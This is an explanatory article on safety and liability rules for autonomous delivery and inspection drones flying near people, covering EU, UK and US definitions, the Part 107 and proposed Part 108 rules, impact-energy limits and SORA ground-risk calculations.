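# Liability and safety rules for autonomous drones flying close to people, roads and bridges

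## Self-flying drones, the parties behind them and the rules that bind them

An autonomous drone is an uncrewed aircraft whose software chooses and flies its path, whether or not a person is watching. Companies use such drones to deliver parcels and to inspect bridges, roads and power lines, which brings the aircraft close to people who have no part in the flight. Safety rules determine whether a flight may take place, and liability rules determine who pays if it injures someone or damages something. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules with a pilot in mind and are now adapting them to aircraft flown almost entirely by software. The rules affect more people as drone delivery spreads. Gunn (2026), in *Amazon expanding drone deliveries to 500 cities*, reported in August that Amazon was extending its drone service to nearly 500 cities across the United States.

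### A delivery and a bridge inspection

In a typical delivery, a customer orders a bottle of shampoo and a worker at a depot loads it into a drone. Software plots a route over a few miles of houses and streets, and the drone flies to the customer's back garden, drops the parcel and returns. An employee at a control centre watches the flight on a screen and can order the drone to hold, land or turn back, but on most days doesn't need to.

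The company that runs this service is the operator. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019), the main EU law on drone flights, defines the term to include any person or company that operates a drone or intends to. The employee at the screen is a remote pilot in EU and UK law. The manufacturer made the aircraft, or had another firm make it and sells it under its own name. The autonomy software developer wrote the code that picks the route and detects obstacles. This developer may be the manufacturer or a supplier whose name appears nowhere on the drone. A traffic management provider may supply data or services that keep the drone apart from other aircraft. Under proposed US rules summarized in the Federal Aviation Administration's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, an operator could do this job itself or contract with another company. The drone also crosses a road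 whose owner has no contract with any of these companies and probably does not know about the flight.

An engineering firm might inspect a road bridge for cracks on behalf of a highway authority. Its drone flies along the underside of the deck while the software keeps it a fixed distance from the concrete. A technician watches from the river bank. Cars pass overhead, and a footpath runs below. The firm is the operator, the technician is the remote pilot, and there may be no traffic management provider. The bridge's owner matters far more than the road's owner did in the delivery, because it is the client, may control access to the site, and would be the claimant if the drone damaged the structure. Owners may also gain some say over flights they did not order. *FAA Weighs Drone Restrictions Near Critical Infrastructure* (Ryan, 2026) describes a proposed US rule that would create a process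 for limiting drone flights near certain fixed sites.

The software developer is the easiest party to overlook. The FAA fact sheet lists the records that operators, manufacturers and traffic management providers would have to keep, but none for a company that only writes autonomy software. Presumably the regulator would get the information it needs about the code from one of the other three.

### What counts as an autonomous operation

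Both of these drones are autonomous in the everyday sense, but neither flight is an "autonomous operation" under EU law. Article 2(17) of the European Commission's regulation reserves that term for a flight in which the aircraft "operates without the remote pilot being able to intervene". The United Kingdom kept this definition after leaving the EU. The Law Commission (2024), the public body that reviews the law of England and Wales, adopted the definition when it began consulting on self-flying aircraft, and noted that "highly automated" aviation has no legal definition.

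The other half of the test is the definition of a remote pilot. A glossary from Edinburgh Napier University defines a remote pilot as the person who is responsible for the safety of the flight and who either works the controls by hand or watches the drone fly itself while "remaining able to intervene and change the course at any time". An employee who supervises deliveries this way for a year is the remote pilot on every flight, even if they never intervene.

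The Law Commission's *Aviation Autonomy* (2026), the summary of a final report published on 20 May 2026, acknowledges that this sets a high bar for autonomous operations and a low threshold for piloted ones, but recommends keeping the line where it is. Some of those consulted had envisaged a new role, the "flight supervisor", who would oversee many aircraft and step in only by exception. The Commission considers such a person already a remote pilot because they have the power to override the system. It found the two roles too hard to tell apart at present, and it wanted to stay consistent with the Chicago Convention, the treaty that underlies international aviation law.

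The argument for this position is accountability, since an identifiable person is responsible for every flight short of full autonomy. But the definition sets no minimum for how quickly or how well that person must be able to react. Someone watching a dozen drones on a screen may be able to intervene in any one flight but have little chance of doing so in time. The duties that the pilot and the operator each owe the regulator in that situation are a separate and less settled matter.

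Many drones fly home by themselves when they lose the radio link to the pilot, and nobody can intervene during that time. *GM1 Article 2(17) Definitions*, guidance from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), nevertheless classes this as a pre-programmed emergency procedure rather than an autonomous operation. *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?* (2020), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), describes an autonomous drone as one that uses artificial intelligence to cope with unforeseen emergencies without a pilot, and an automatic drone as one that flies routes the operator set beforehand. EASA's distinction depends on the drone's capabilities, whereas Article 2(17) depends on whether the pilot can intervene. A delivery drone that finds its own way around an unexpected obstacle while an employee watches and can intervene could therefore be autonomous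 by EASA's description, even though its flight is not an autonomous operation under Article 2(17). The regulation's test prevails because the regulation is binding law and EASA's web answer is not.

American usage of "autonomous" is looser. Guidance on the current US rules, reproduced by the law firm Rupprecht Law, describes a remote pilot who sends an "autonomous aircraft" commands such as to climb, land or return home. For longer flights, the FAA now proposes to replace the pilot with a "flight coordinator", who oversees the aircraft, intervenes if necessary and needs no pilot certificate. The agency wrote in the proposal, as quoted by the trade news site DroneXL (2025), that "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease". A person doing the same job in Germany or the UK would be a remote pilot.

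### Safety rules, liability and insurance

Suppose the delivery drone hits a thin cable above a residential street, falls, and breaks a cyclist's collarbone. Three separate systems are relevant to the accident.

Safety regulation applied mainly before the flight, when a regulator had to decide whether the operator could fly over that street, with which aircraft and under what conditions. If the operator broke those conditions, the regulator can punish it or withdraw its permission, but neither pays the cyclist's medical bills. For those she needs civil liability, the law under which one party must compensate another for harm. An operator may owe her damages even if it had every permission it needed, and one that flew without permission may face a penalty even if it hurt nobody and owes no damages. If the operator is a small contractor, a judgment for a serious injury could exceed everything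 the firm owns, and how much the victim receives then depends on its insurance.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. To win a negligence claim, the cyclist would have to show, for example, that the operator sent the drone out even though its own staff had reported the forward camera as faulty.

Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm whether or not one was careless. If the operator is strictly liable, the injured person only has to prove that the drone hit her and caused the injury, regardless of the camera's condition.

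A product is defective if it is less safe than the law requires, and its manufacturer can be liable for the defect. She would argue against the manufacturer that a delivery drone ought to detect the kind of cable that hangs over ordinary streets, and that this one could not.

One crash can support more than one of these claims, which differ mostly in the evidence the victim needs. A negligence claim needs evidence from inside the operator's business, and a defect claim needs engineering evidence about sensors and code, which an injured cyclist would struggle to get. Under strict liability she needs neither. Who counts as a pilot also matters much less to her, because she does not have to show that anyone was careless. In a negligence claim that question matters a good deal, because the less the humans did, the harder it is to identify something one of them did wrong.

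The Law Commission explains that British aviation law already imposes strict liability, so an aircraft operator must pay for damage to third parties even if it was not at fault. The Commission expects this system to keep applying to air carriers that use remotely piloted and autonomous aircraft, but says more may need to be done on product liability for aircraft that rely on artificial intelligence. The EU already has a new product liability law that covers software. The UK government's full response to the Commission is due within a year of publication, by May 2027.

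### The regulators and the three European categories

In the United States, the FAA writes and enforces the drone rules. In the EU, EASA prepares rules and publishes guidance, the European Commission adopts the regulations, and a national authority in the country where the operator is registered grants permission for particular flights. In the UK, the Civil Aviation Authority grants permissions under the version of the EU regulation that Britain retained.

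That regulation sorts flights by risk into three categories, whatever their purpose. In the open category, the operator needs no prior permission. Under Article 4 of the European Commission's text, the drone must weigh less than 25 kilograms at take-off, stay within 120 metres of the ground and, with narrow exceptions, remain in the remote pilot's sight. It must also keep a safe distance from people, never fly over a crowd too dense to disperse, and not drop anything. The open category excludes autonomous operations because, according to EASA, they need a level of technical verification that the category has no means of providing. The CAA's *AMC1 UAS.OPEN.060(2)(d) Responsibilities of the Remote Pilot* also excludes them in the UK, and adds that the pilot must be able to take control at any time.

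A flight that fails any of these conditions moves up to the specific category. The operator must then assess the risk to people on the ground and to other aircraft, propose measures to reduce it, and aim to match the safety of crewed aviation. The usual method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, or SORA. If the authority considers the risks adequately reduced, it issues an authorisation. An operator can avoid case-by-case applications by declaring that it will follow a "standard scenario", a type of flight for which the regulation already lists the precautions, or by earning a certificate that lets it approve some of its own operations.

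The rules for the certified category are the closest to those for airliners. The category covers flights over dense crowds, the carriage of people, and dangerous cargo that could put bystanders at high risk in an accident. An authority can also place a flight in this category if it concludes that the risk can't be controlled without certification. For all these flights, the drone and the operator must be certified and, where applicable, the remote pilot must be licensed.

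The shampoo delivery belongs in the specific category because the drone flies out of sight and drops its load, either of which would be enough. The bridge inspection could remain in the open category as long as the technician can see the drone and it keeps a safe distance from anyone on the footpath. But the regulation counts every flight that is not within visual line of sight as beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), regardless of distance, so a plan that takes the drone behind a pier thirty metres from the technician requires an authorisation.

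### Part 107 and Part 108

The United States regulates small drones through a single rule, Part 107, with a long list of exceptions. The rule dates from 2016. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, it covers drones of up to 55 pounds, and a 2021 amendment allowed some flights over people. Under *§ 107.19 Remote pilot in command*, in the official online text (eCFR), each flight has a designated pilot who is directly responsible for it. The pilot, or a chain of observers, must also keep the drone in sight. *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, points out that these requirements suited the simple flights the FAA had in mind in 2016, and that anyone who wants to go beyond them generally needs an individual waiver. Delivery companies have mostly taken the harder route of qualifying as air carriers under Part 135, the rule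 for small commercial airlines. Seven drone operators had qualified, according to the FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026).

Part 108 is the FAA's plan to make BVLOS flight routine. Operators would fly at or below 400 feet in areas approved by the agency, with aircraft weighing up to 1,320 pounds including their load. Lower-risk operations would need a permit and higher-risk ones a certificate, which involves a more thorough review. Responsibility would shift from the individual pilot to the company, which CSIS considers a better match for how corporate drone programmes already work.

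The rule has been slow to arrive. An advisory committee that included Amazon and the delivery company Wing began work in June 2021 and produced 70 recommendations. In a 2024 statute, Congress ordered the FAA to publish a proposal by September of that year, but the agency missed the deadline. According to FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*, a draft had reached the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews federal regulations, but went back to the FAA when President Biden left office. In June 2025, President Trump issued an executive order demanding faster work and a final rule by 1 February 2026. The FAA (2025) published its proposal on 7 August, but DroneXL (2026) noted that the February deadline passed without a final rule.

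The main dispute has been over which aircraft must give way. Uncrewed aircraft have long been expected to yield to crewed ones. The proposal would reverse this in much of the low-altitude airspace, unless the crewed aircraft broadcasts its position by radio, is taking off or landing, or is flying in busy controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. The FAA's January notice, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), reported about 3,100 comments, more than half of which touched on this point. The agency reopened the comment period for 14 days, but only for comments on right of way and on how drones and crewed aircraft should detect each other.

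The FAA did not reopen the provisions that protect people on the ground, so those provisions may change less. But the rules for avoiding other aircraft also affect them. The proposal would require drones to detect aircraft that do not broadcast their position, but only in the busiest airspace and over the densest populations. CSIS objects that population density, though a good guide to how much harm a falling drone would do, is a poor guide to whether a drone will meet a helicopter. The objection is sound, because a collision over a thinly populated valley can still bring two aircraft down on a road.

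The FAA sent the final text of Part 108 to OIRA on 10 July 2026. Harrison (2026), writing for a helicopter industry association in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, reported that the text was not yet public, so any detailed account of Part 108 rests on the August 2025 proposal. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the rule was still under review on 3 December 2026. The 2024 statute gives the FAA 16 months from the date of the proposal, which makes the deadline 7 December. Given the agency's record with the two earlier deadlines, that date is weak evidence of when the rule will appear. Until the rule takes effect, an American firm that wants to fly its drone out of sight along a bridge must still apply for permission under the existing rules.

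## Limits on how hard a drone may hit a person

The rules for small drones protect bystanders mainly by limiting the injury a single impact can cause. Regulators assume that some drones will fall, so they restrict weight, speed or energy to levels at which a person underneath would probably escape serious harm. This works reasonably well for camera drones but fails for an aircraft as heavy as Amazon's delivery drone, mostly because its weight gives it too much energy when it falls.

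### The energy of a moving drone

A flying drone's kinetic energy in joules is E = ½mv², where m is its mass in kilograms and v is its speed in metres per second. Doubling the mass doubles the energy, but doubling the speed quadruples it.

Many of the rules change at a drone weight of 250 grams. A drone of that weight flying at 19 metres per second (about 43 miles per hour) has a kinetic energy of ½ × 0.25 × 19², or about 45 joules.

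Amazon's MK30 delivery drone weighs 78 pounds, and up to 83.2 pounds at take-off with a parcel. The FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision* (2026), an environmental assessment of Amazon's plans for Texas, gives these weights and a maximum cruising speed of 73 miles per hour. At that speed and the maximum take-off weight (32.6 metres per second and 37.7 kilograms), the drone's kinetic energy is ½ × 37.7 × 32.6², or about 20,000 joules. This is more than 440 times the energy of the small drone. The MK30's greater mass accounts for a factor of about 150 and its higher speed for a factor of three.

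American rules express energy in foot-pounds. One foot-pound is the energy needed to lift one pound by one foot, or about 1.36 joules. The small drone carries 33 foot-pounds and the MK30 about 14,800.

Both figures are for level flight. A drone that loses power speeds up as it falls until air resistance balances its weight, at terminal velocity. In a short fall, air resistance has little effect, and the energy in foot-pounds is the drone's weight in pounds times the height in feet. The MK30 releases parcels from about 13 feet, so if its motors failed at that moment, it would hit the ground with about 1,080 foot-pounds of energy.

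### The four American categories

Until 2021, a pilot working under Part 107 generally needed a waiver to fly over bystanders. The FAA's *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Over People* (2021) replaced most of those waivers with four categories. The agency had issued 175 waivers by September 2020, and no holder had reported an injury or property damage above $500. That record is encouraging but limited, because the number of waivers does not show how many hours drones flew over people.

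The eCFR's *Operations Over Human Beings* currently limits Category 1 to drones that weigh 0.55 pounds (250 grams) or less, including anything attached. The pilot can check this with a kitchen scale and needs no declaration from the manufacturer. Boeing also wanted an energy limit, but the FAA decided that testing for one would defeat the purpose of a simple category.

Category 2 covers heavier drones. They must not cause an injury as severe as a rigid object would cause by transferring 11 foot-pounds (15 joules) of energy to a person. Category 3 raises the figure to 25 foot-pounds (34 joules) but compensates by restricting where the drone may fly. The pilot may fly it over a closed site where everyone has had notice of the flight. Elsewhere it may pass over people but not linger, unless they are taking part in the operation, under a roof or inside a parked vehicle. Separate conditions apply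 to flights over people in moving vehicles.

A Category 3 drone may never fly over an open-air assembly. In the other categories, sustained flight over an assembly, such as hovering or circling, is lawful if the drone has Remote ID, which broadcasts its identity and position. Remote ID helps the police find a pilot but does not soften an impact. If a Category 2 drone hovers over a concert, only the limit on injury, the requirements for its blades and the ban on known defects protect the audience.

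The first three categories also exclude any drone with exposed rotating parts that would lacerate skin. The FAA defines a laceration as a cut that goes all the way through the skin, so a blade that only grazes it is acceptable. Manufacturers objected that guards make a drone handle worse. The agency replied that manufacturers could instead use soft blades or stop the rotors before contact, provided they show that the method works in all likely failures. A system that uses software to detect people would have to work even when the software's sensors had failed.

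Category 4 has no fixed injury limit. The drone needs an airworthiness certificate, the same approval that crewed aircraft hold, and its operating limitations must not prohibit flight over people. The owner must also have it maintained and keep records. The FAA added this category after commenters complained that the agency had focused on how severe a crash would be and ignored how reliable the drone was. The FAA pointed out that crewed aircraft fly with unguarded rotors because certification and operating limits make a collision with a bystander unlikely.

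For Categories 2 and 3, the manufacturer usually has to prove compliance. It must use an FAA-accepted test method, then submit a declaration that a particular model has passed. It must also label each drone and tell the public and the FAA about defects that take the model outside the limits. The FAA can withdraw its acceptance of the declaration if the drone no longer complies. The manufacturer has to keep its supporting evidence for only two years after production ends, and many drones will fly longer than that.

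A drone model may qualify for more than one category if it has separate flight modes, such as one that keeps it low enough to limit the energy of a fall. The pilot must not be able to switch modes by accident. On an autonomous drone, the code that enforces the height limit may be the only thing that keeps a fall within the injury limit.

### Why the test concerns energy transferred to the body

The 250-gram drone in the earlier calculation carries 33 foot-pounds of energy, more than the limits of 11 for Category 2 and 25 for Category 3, yet it may fly over people without an impact test. This is consistent because the limits apply to the energy that reaches the body, not all the energy the drone carries.

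The FAA's rule compares the injury a drone would cause with the injury from a rigid object that transfers 11 foot-pounds of energy. A drone may carry far more energy than that, as long as the resulting injury is less severe. The FAA took its figures from the Range Commanders Council, whose standards deal with debris at American test ranges and assume that a rigid object transfers all its energy. A metal fragment that strikes a skull keeps its shape and delivers nearly all its energy to one small area, but a plastic drone may bend, break or glance off, and much of its energy never reaches the person.

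Much of the evidence for this difference comes from the Alliance for System Safety of UAS through Research Excellence (ASSURE), a group of universities whose crash research the FAA funded. Mississippi State University announced the first results in 2017. It listed three dominant types of injury, of which blunt force trauma was the most significant. That first phase had limited money and scope. ASSURE's *UAS Ground Collision Severity Evaluation Phase II* reports that it left 23 gaps in knowledge, and that a peer review sponsored by the FAA helped set the questions for the second phase. Arterburn, Olivares and Bolte (2021) reported on the second phase, which ran from 2017 to 2019, in *Task A14*.

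According to the FAA, the researchers ran more than 500 impact tests and simulations across both phases. They used 16 kinds of fixed-wing and multi-rotor drone, as well as other objects and payloads, weighing 0.75 to 13.2 pounds, at speeds from low to terminal velocity. They used wooden blocks to represent the rigid object.

The team first used crash-test dummies to look for the point at which an impact would cause a serious but non-lethal injury. It graded injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) to 6, where 3 means serious. A dummy only approximates a human body, so the team then tested human cadavers and compared the two sets of thresholds.

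One of their measures, the head injury criterion (HIC15), came from car safety. It is the highest value of (t₂ − t₁) × a^2.5 over any stretch of the impact up to 15 milliseconds long, where t₂ − t₁ is the length of the stretch in seconds and a is the head's average acceleration during it, in multiples of gravity. Because of the exponent, a short, violent jolt scores much higher than a longer push that changes the head's speed by the same amount. A drone that crumples spreads the blow over more time, so it scores lower.

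The clearest numbers are for the DJI Phantom 3, a common camera drone. The FAA's analysis of the ASSURE data found that the drone needed 130 foot-pounds of energy before impact to produce the same HIC15 value as a rigid object with 11 foot-pounds, or nearly twelve times as much energy. To match a rigid object with 25 foot-pounds, it needed 220, or nearly nine times as much.

These ratios hold for one model in one orientation and for one measure of head injury. ASSURE also found that small changes in the drone's angle, its point of contact or the alignment of its centre of gravity with the skull greatly changed the energy transferred. A test that drops every drone flat on its belly could miss the worst case, so the FAA expects a test method to consider how each type of drone is most likely to hit someone after a typical failure.

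### Disputes over the thresholds

In the second phase, researchers concluded that the Range Commanders Council's fatality data were, in words quoted by Unmanned Airspace, "overly conservative and largely not applicable" to elastic drones. They also found their own preliminary thresholds for head impacts too strict. In its comments on the proposed rule, ASSURE argued that the FAA should drop the comparison with a rigid object and use the car industry's measures. Drone manufacturers and trade groups agreed.

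The FAA kept its limits and replied that the critics had misread them. The rule limits the injury a drone may cause, not the drone's total energy, and an applicant may use automotive measures to show that the injury is small enough. This is a good answer to the complaint that the limits are too strict. It is less convincing on ASSURE's other complaint, that manufacturers would not know how to test, because someone has to establish what injury the rigid object causes before a drone can be compared with it. The FAA expected industry standards bodies to do this once for everyone and said it would probably accept a method based on ASSURE's.

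Other commenters thought the limits were too lenient. New York City asked what they would mean for infants and elderly people. The FAA said its 11 foot-pound limit was based on the average risk across children and adults in various positions. Averaging is a common way to set a public limit, but it could allow a blow that most adults would survive without serious injury and that would harm a small child much more.

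EASA, which had re-examined older head-injury experiments, objected that the American limits were too cautious. The comparable European limit is 80 joules, or 59 foot-pounds, more than twice the Category 3 figure. The FAA replied that European drones in that class must also meet requirements for structural strength, navigation and radio links, and that without these a higher limit would permit unacceptable injuries. This reply mixes the likelihood of a crash with its severity, since a stronger airframe and a better radio link reduce only the likelihood. Europe allows a harder impact in exchange for more assurance that it will not happen, and the FAA chose not to do so for drones without a certificate. The FAA's two limits were unchanged in the eCFR text of June 2026.

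### Class marks and distances in Europe and Britain

In the European open category, a drone's class mark determines how close it may fly to "uninvolved" people, those with no part in the flight. The mark is the manufacturer's declaration that the drone meets a set of design requirements. EASA's *Annex to Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945* contains the limits for each class, and EASA's *UAS.OPEN.010 General provisions* contains the main distance rules. The table shows the EU rules for the three classes that may fly closest to people.

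| Class | Design limits | Uninvolved people |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Under 250 g; at most 19 m/s in level flight | May fly over individuals, though pilots should avoid it where possible |
| C1 | Under 900 g, or under 80 J transmitted to a head at terminal velocity; at most 19 m/s in level flight | Pilot must reasonably expect to fly over nobody, and must keep any unexpected overflight short |
| C2 | Under 4 kg; low-speed mode of at most 3 m/s, except on fixed-wing drones | No overflight; at least 30 m away, or 5 m in low-speed mode |

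Europe bans open-category drones from flying over crowds, with or without Remote ID, so it is stricter than the United States on this point. Heavier open-category drones must stay well away from people. Drones must also limit injury from their propellers, although the EU text has no equivalent of the American test for cut skin.

A C1 drone has to meet only one of the limits, so a manufacturer that keeps its drone under 900 grams does not have to measure energy transfer. At 19 metres per second, such a drone carries up to 162 joules of kinetic energy, about twice the 80-joule limit, though a head would absorb only part of that. The European Commission also used 80 joules of transferred energy in its 2019 regulation as one of the criteria for deciding which operators must register.

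For C2 drones, the low-speed mode greatly reduces the energy of a sideways collision. A 4-kilogram drone at 3 metres per second carries 18 joules, less than the 250-gram drone at full speed. But the mode does not help if the drone drops. It would land with nearly 400 joules from a height of 10 metres, so the rules also require distance from uninvolved people. The pilot measures this distance from the spot where the drone would land in a vertical fall. EASA's guidance adds a "1:1 rule", under which a drone 30 metres up should be at least 30 metres to the side of anyone uninvolved. If the bridge inspectors described earlier used a C2 drone, they would have to keep these distances from walkers on the footpath, and could go down to 5 metres only after considering the weather, the drone's performance and how well they had closed off the area.

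Britain has kept this structure but changed the labels. New models placed on the market since 1 January 2026 need a mark from UK0 to UK6. The CAA's *Class marks* lists weight limits of 250 grams for UK0, 900 grams for UK1 and 4 kilograms for UK2. The subcategories are now called Over People, Near People and Far from People. The CAA's *Getting what you need to fly legally* allows both UK0 and UK1 drones to fly over uninvolved people, which is less strict than the EU's rule for C1. Drones in Far from People must stay at least 50 metres from uninvolved people and 150 metres from residential, commercial, industrial and recreational areas.

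Older drones without a class mark may fly near people if they weigh under 2 kilograms, but the CAA's *UAS.OPEN.030 UAS operations in subcategory Near People (A2)* requires them to stay 50 metres from anyone uninvolved. A UK2 drone may fly as close as 30 metres. The CAA will treat European marks as equivalent to British ones only until the end of 2027. An 800-gram drone with a C1 mark may fly over people in Britain today, but from January 2028 it will count as unmarked and have to stay 50 metres away, even though it could do no more harm than before.

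### EASA's proposals of 2026

DroneXL (2026) reported in February that EASA had begun to revise the European classes because of the European Commission's action plan on drone security. According to DroneXL, the resulting draft, NPA 2026-103, would lower the weight at which training and registration become compulsory from 250 to 100 grams. Most operators of smaller drones with cameras already have to register, so the main new requirement for them would be an online theory course. Remote ID would also become compulsory above 100 grams, and a drone equipped with it could not take off until the operator had entered a valid registration number. C0 drones currently need no Remote ID, so their design requirements would have to change.

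The changes DroneXL describes would not alter the 80-joule limit or the distances from people. DroneXL objects that registration will not stop hostile operators because they will not register, and this is surely right. But registration could help someone injured by a careless hobbyist's drone, who cannot claim against an operator she cannot identify.

EASA also wants to expand the open category, which Mobility Alliance's *EASA survey on simplification of 2019/947* lists among the agency's main aims for the year. According to Unmanned Airspace, the reason is that many flights over towns within the pilot's sight are repetitive and low-risk but still require a lengthy individual assessment. If these flights move into the open category, people below will depend more on preset limits and less on an authority's assessment of each flight. DroneXL expects the first changes to take effect from mid-2028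 and the full framework no earlier than 2031.

### Why large delivery drones need another kind of permission

The MK30 is too heavy for any of these arrangements. Part 107's 55-pound limit also applies to Category 4, so the MK30 would not qualify even with an airworthiness certificate. The open category's limit is 25 kilograms, about two-thirds of the MK30's loaded weight.

Higher energy limits would make no difference to the MK30. If it behaved like a rigid object, it would reach the Category 3 limit of 25 foot-pounds after falling less than four inches. If it yielded on impact as well as the Phantom 3 did in the HIC15 comparison, a generous assumption for a machine of this size, it would still reach the limit after falling about two feet eight inches. It normally cruises between 180 and 377 feet up. A parachute would have to slow it to about 1.3 metres per second, a walking pace, to bring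 its total energy down to 25 foot-pounds.

Some delivery drones are light enough for Part 107, but the four categories do not remove the duty to keep the drone in sight. Delivery companies therefore still need Part 135 approval in the United States, or permission in the specific or certified category in Europe. A regulator that approves a heavy drone by these routes has to accept that an impact could kill someone, so it needs to know how often the drone is likely to crash and how many people will be underneath. The risk also depends on the number of flights. Amazon's Texas plan allows for up to 1,000 deliveries a day from each of 22 sites. At that maximum, a rate of one crash per million flights would mean a crash about every six and a half weeks.

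## Calculating the risk to everyone below the route

In the EU and Britain, operators usually use SORA to show that a heavy drone will crash rarely enough and over few enough people. It is based on a short formula for expected deaths. The formula is sound, but nobody knows precisely how often a new drone will crash or how many people will be outdoors underneath it. The FAA's proposed Part 108 would instead restrict flights according to the population density below them.

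### Expected deaths per flight hour

The expected number of deaths is the product of four quantities:

expected deaths per flight hour = rate of uncontrolled crashes × area struck × people per unit area × chance that a person struck dies

The crash rate covers only crashes in which neither the software nor a person controls where the drone comes down. The area struck is the ground where the drone would hit a standing person. It is usually larger than the drone, because the drone tends to come down at an angle and may slide. EASA calculates this area as if every drone came down like a fixed-wing aircraft, which covers more ground and so makes the estimate more cautious.

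Suppose a delivery drone flies over a suburb with 2,500 people per square kilometre and would strike an area of 100 square metres if it crashed. That density is 0.0025 people per square metre, so the crash area contains 0.25 people on average. If a crash kills everyone in that area, four crashes cause one death on average. A target of one death per million flight hours then allows at most four uncontrolled crashes per million hours, or one every 250,000 hours.

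The table shows how roofs, a parachute or a quieter route would change that limit. The figures for roofs and parachutes are illustrative.

| Situation | Expected deaths per crash | Crashes allowed per million flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone outdoors, no parachute | 0.25 | 4 |
| Nine in ten people under roofs the drone cannot break | 0.025 | 40 |
| Parachute that always opens and cuts the chance of death to one in ten | 0.025 | 40 |
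| The same parachute, opening in nine crashes out of ten | 0.0475 | 21 |
| Route over 250 people per km² | 0.025 | 40 |
| Roofs, plus the parachute that always opens | 0.0025 | 400 |

For the same risk to people below, a drone whose parachute fails one time in ten can crash only about half as often as one with a perfect parachute. A parachute also needs height to open, so it would do little for a drone hovering 13 feet above a garden to release a parcel. And it lets the drone drift, perhaps over people who were not below the route.

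The reductions can be multiplied together only if they are independent. For example, an operator that moves its route from a housing estate to a park will fly over fewer people, but the people in the park have no roof to protect them.

### The target in the current rules

The target in the example is close to the official one. The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of aviation regulators that drafts model rules, developed SORA. JARUS (2024) released version 2.5, and the EU and Britain have each adapted it. The EU text, in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), sets the target at fewer than one death per million flight hours among people on the ground who have no part in the operation. For collisions with crewed aircraft, the target is fewer than one per 10 million flight hours where pilots are mainly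 responsible for keeping aircraft apart, and fewer than one per billion where air traffic control is responsible.

JARUS chose these values so that drones would pose no more risk to third parties than crewed aviation does. Under the UK CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*, an application that follows the British version counts as meeting the JARUS target. The CAA is helping JARUS update the accident data and check the assumptions behind the figure, and it plans to publish its own targets.

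Because the target is a rate per flight hour, the number of deaths it allows rises as drones fly more hours. If Amazon flew the maximum number of flights in its Texas plan, at 15 minutes each, they would total a million hours in about six months. SORA does not apply in Texas, but a rate of one death per million hours would mean about two deaths a year there. Residents near a depot would bear more of that risk than people who live farther away, because every flight starts and ends at the depot.

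The target also covers only deaths, so the cyclist with the broken collarbone would not count towards it. EASA uses deaths because they are well defined and almost never go unreported. But a drone light enough to injure people without killing them could meet the target and still hurt many. SORA also leaves out liability and insurance, so an authorisation does not show that the operator could pay for the harm it causes.

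### The ground risk class in SORA 2.5

SORA replaces the formula's arithmetic with tables. The operator first describes the flight and marks out where it will take place. The contingency volume is a margin around the planned flight path in which the crew should be able to correct a deviation. The ground risk buffer is the strip of land around that margin where an out-of-control drone should come down. As a first estimate, the buffer can be as wide as the drone's height above the ground.

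The operator then looks up the ground risk class, using the drone's size, its maximum speed and the highest population density in the marked area. The table gives the classes for drones of up to 8 metres, and the full version continues to 40 metres.

| People per km² | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled area, no uninvolved people | 1 | 1 | 2 |
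| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Over 50,000 | 7 | 8 | Outside SORA |

From the second row down, each row represents about ten times as many people as the one above and raises the class by one, so each step up in class corresponds to a roughly tenfold increase in the formula's result. A delivery drone 2 metres across with a top speed of 30 metres per second would be in class 6 over the suburb with 2,500 people per square kilometre.

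The operator can lower the class by reducing the risk, and each point off the class corresponds in most cases to a 90 per cent cut in risk. Shelter can lower the class by one or two points, as can restrictions on where or when the drone flies. Observing the ground during the flight, so that the drone can avoid people, lowers it by one. A parachute or another device that softens the impact lowers it by one or two. The first three measures together cannot take the class below that of a controlled area, because they reduce the number of people at risk and a controlled area already has none.

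The credit depends on the measure's robustness. SORA rates how well the measure works and how good the evidence for it is, and the lower rating sets the robustness. Even an excellent parachute has low robustness, and so gets no credit, if the only evidence for it is the applicant's own declaration.

If the delivery drone in class 6 gets a one-point deduction for shelter and another for its parachute, it drops to class 4. Any operation still above class 7 after these deductions falls outside SORA, and the operator must change the plan or consider the certified category.

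### From air risk to safety objectives

The next steps deal with collisions with crewed aircraft. The operator assigns the airspace to one of four air risk classes, from ARC-a, where the drone would hardly ever meet a crewed aircraft, to ARC-d, where it often would. The operator can lower the class by flying only at certain times or within certain boundaries. To deal with the remaining risk, a drone flying out of sight needs a way to detect and avoid other aircraft, unless it stays in ARC-a or observers watch the sky. In ARC-b below 500 feet, EASA expects most drones to avoid aircraft by descending rapidly, which brings them closer to the people below.

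The ground and air risk classes determine the Specific Assurance and Integrity Level, or SAIL, which runs from I to VI. In ARC-b, a final ground risk class of 4 leads to SAIL III, 5 to SAIL IV, 6 to SAIL V and 7 to SAIL VI. In ARC-c the SAIL is at least IV, and in ARC-d it is always VI.

Without its shelter and parachute credits, the delivery drone would be at SAIL V in ARC-b, where the aircraft needs a type certificate from EASA. With them it is at SAIL III, where the national authority may accept the designer's own statement that the design complies. The applicant assembled the evidence for both one-point credits, which determine how much outside scrutiny the aircraft receives.

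A higher SAIL corresponds to a lower acceptable rate of loss of control, but EASA describes the SAIL itself as "not quantitative". An operator can therefore determine its SAIL without stating how often its drone crashes.

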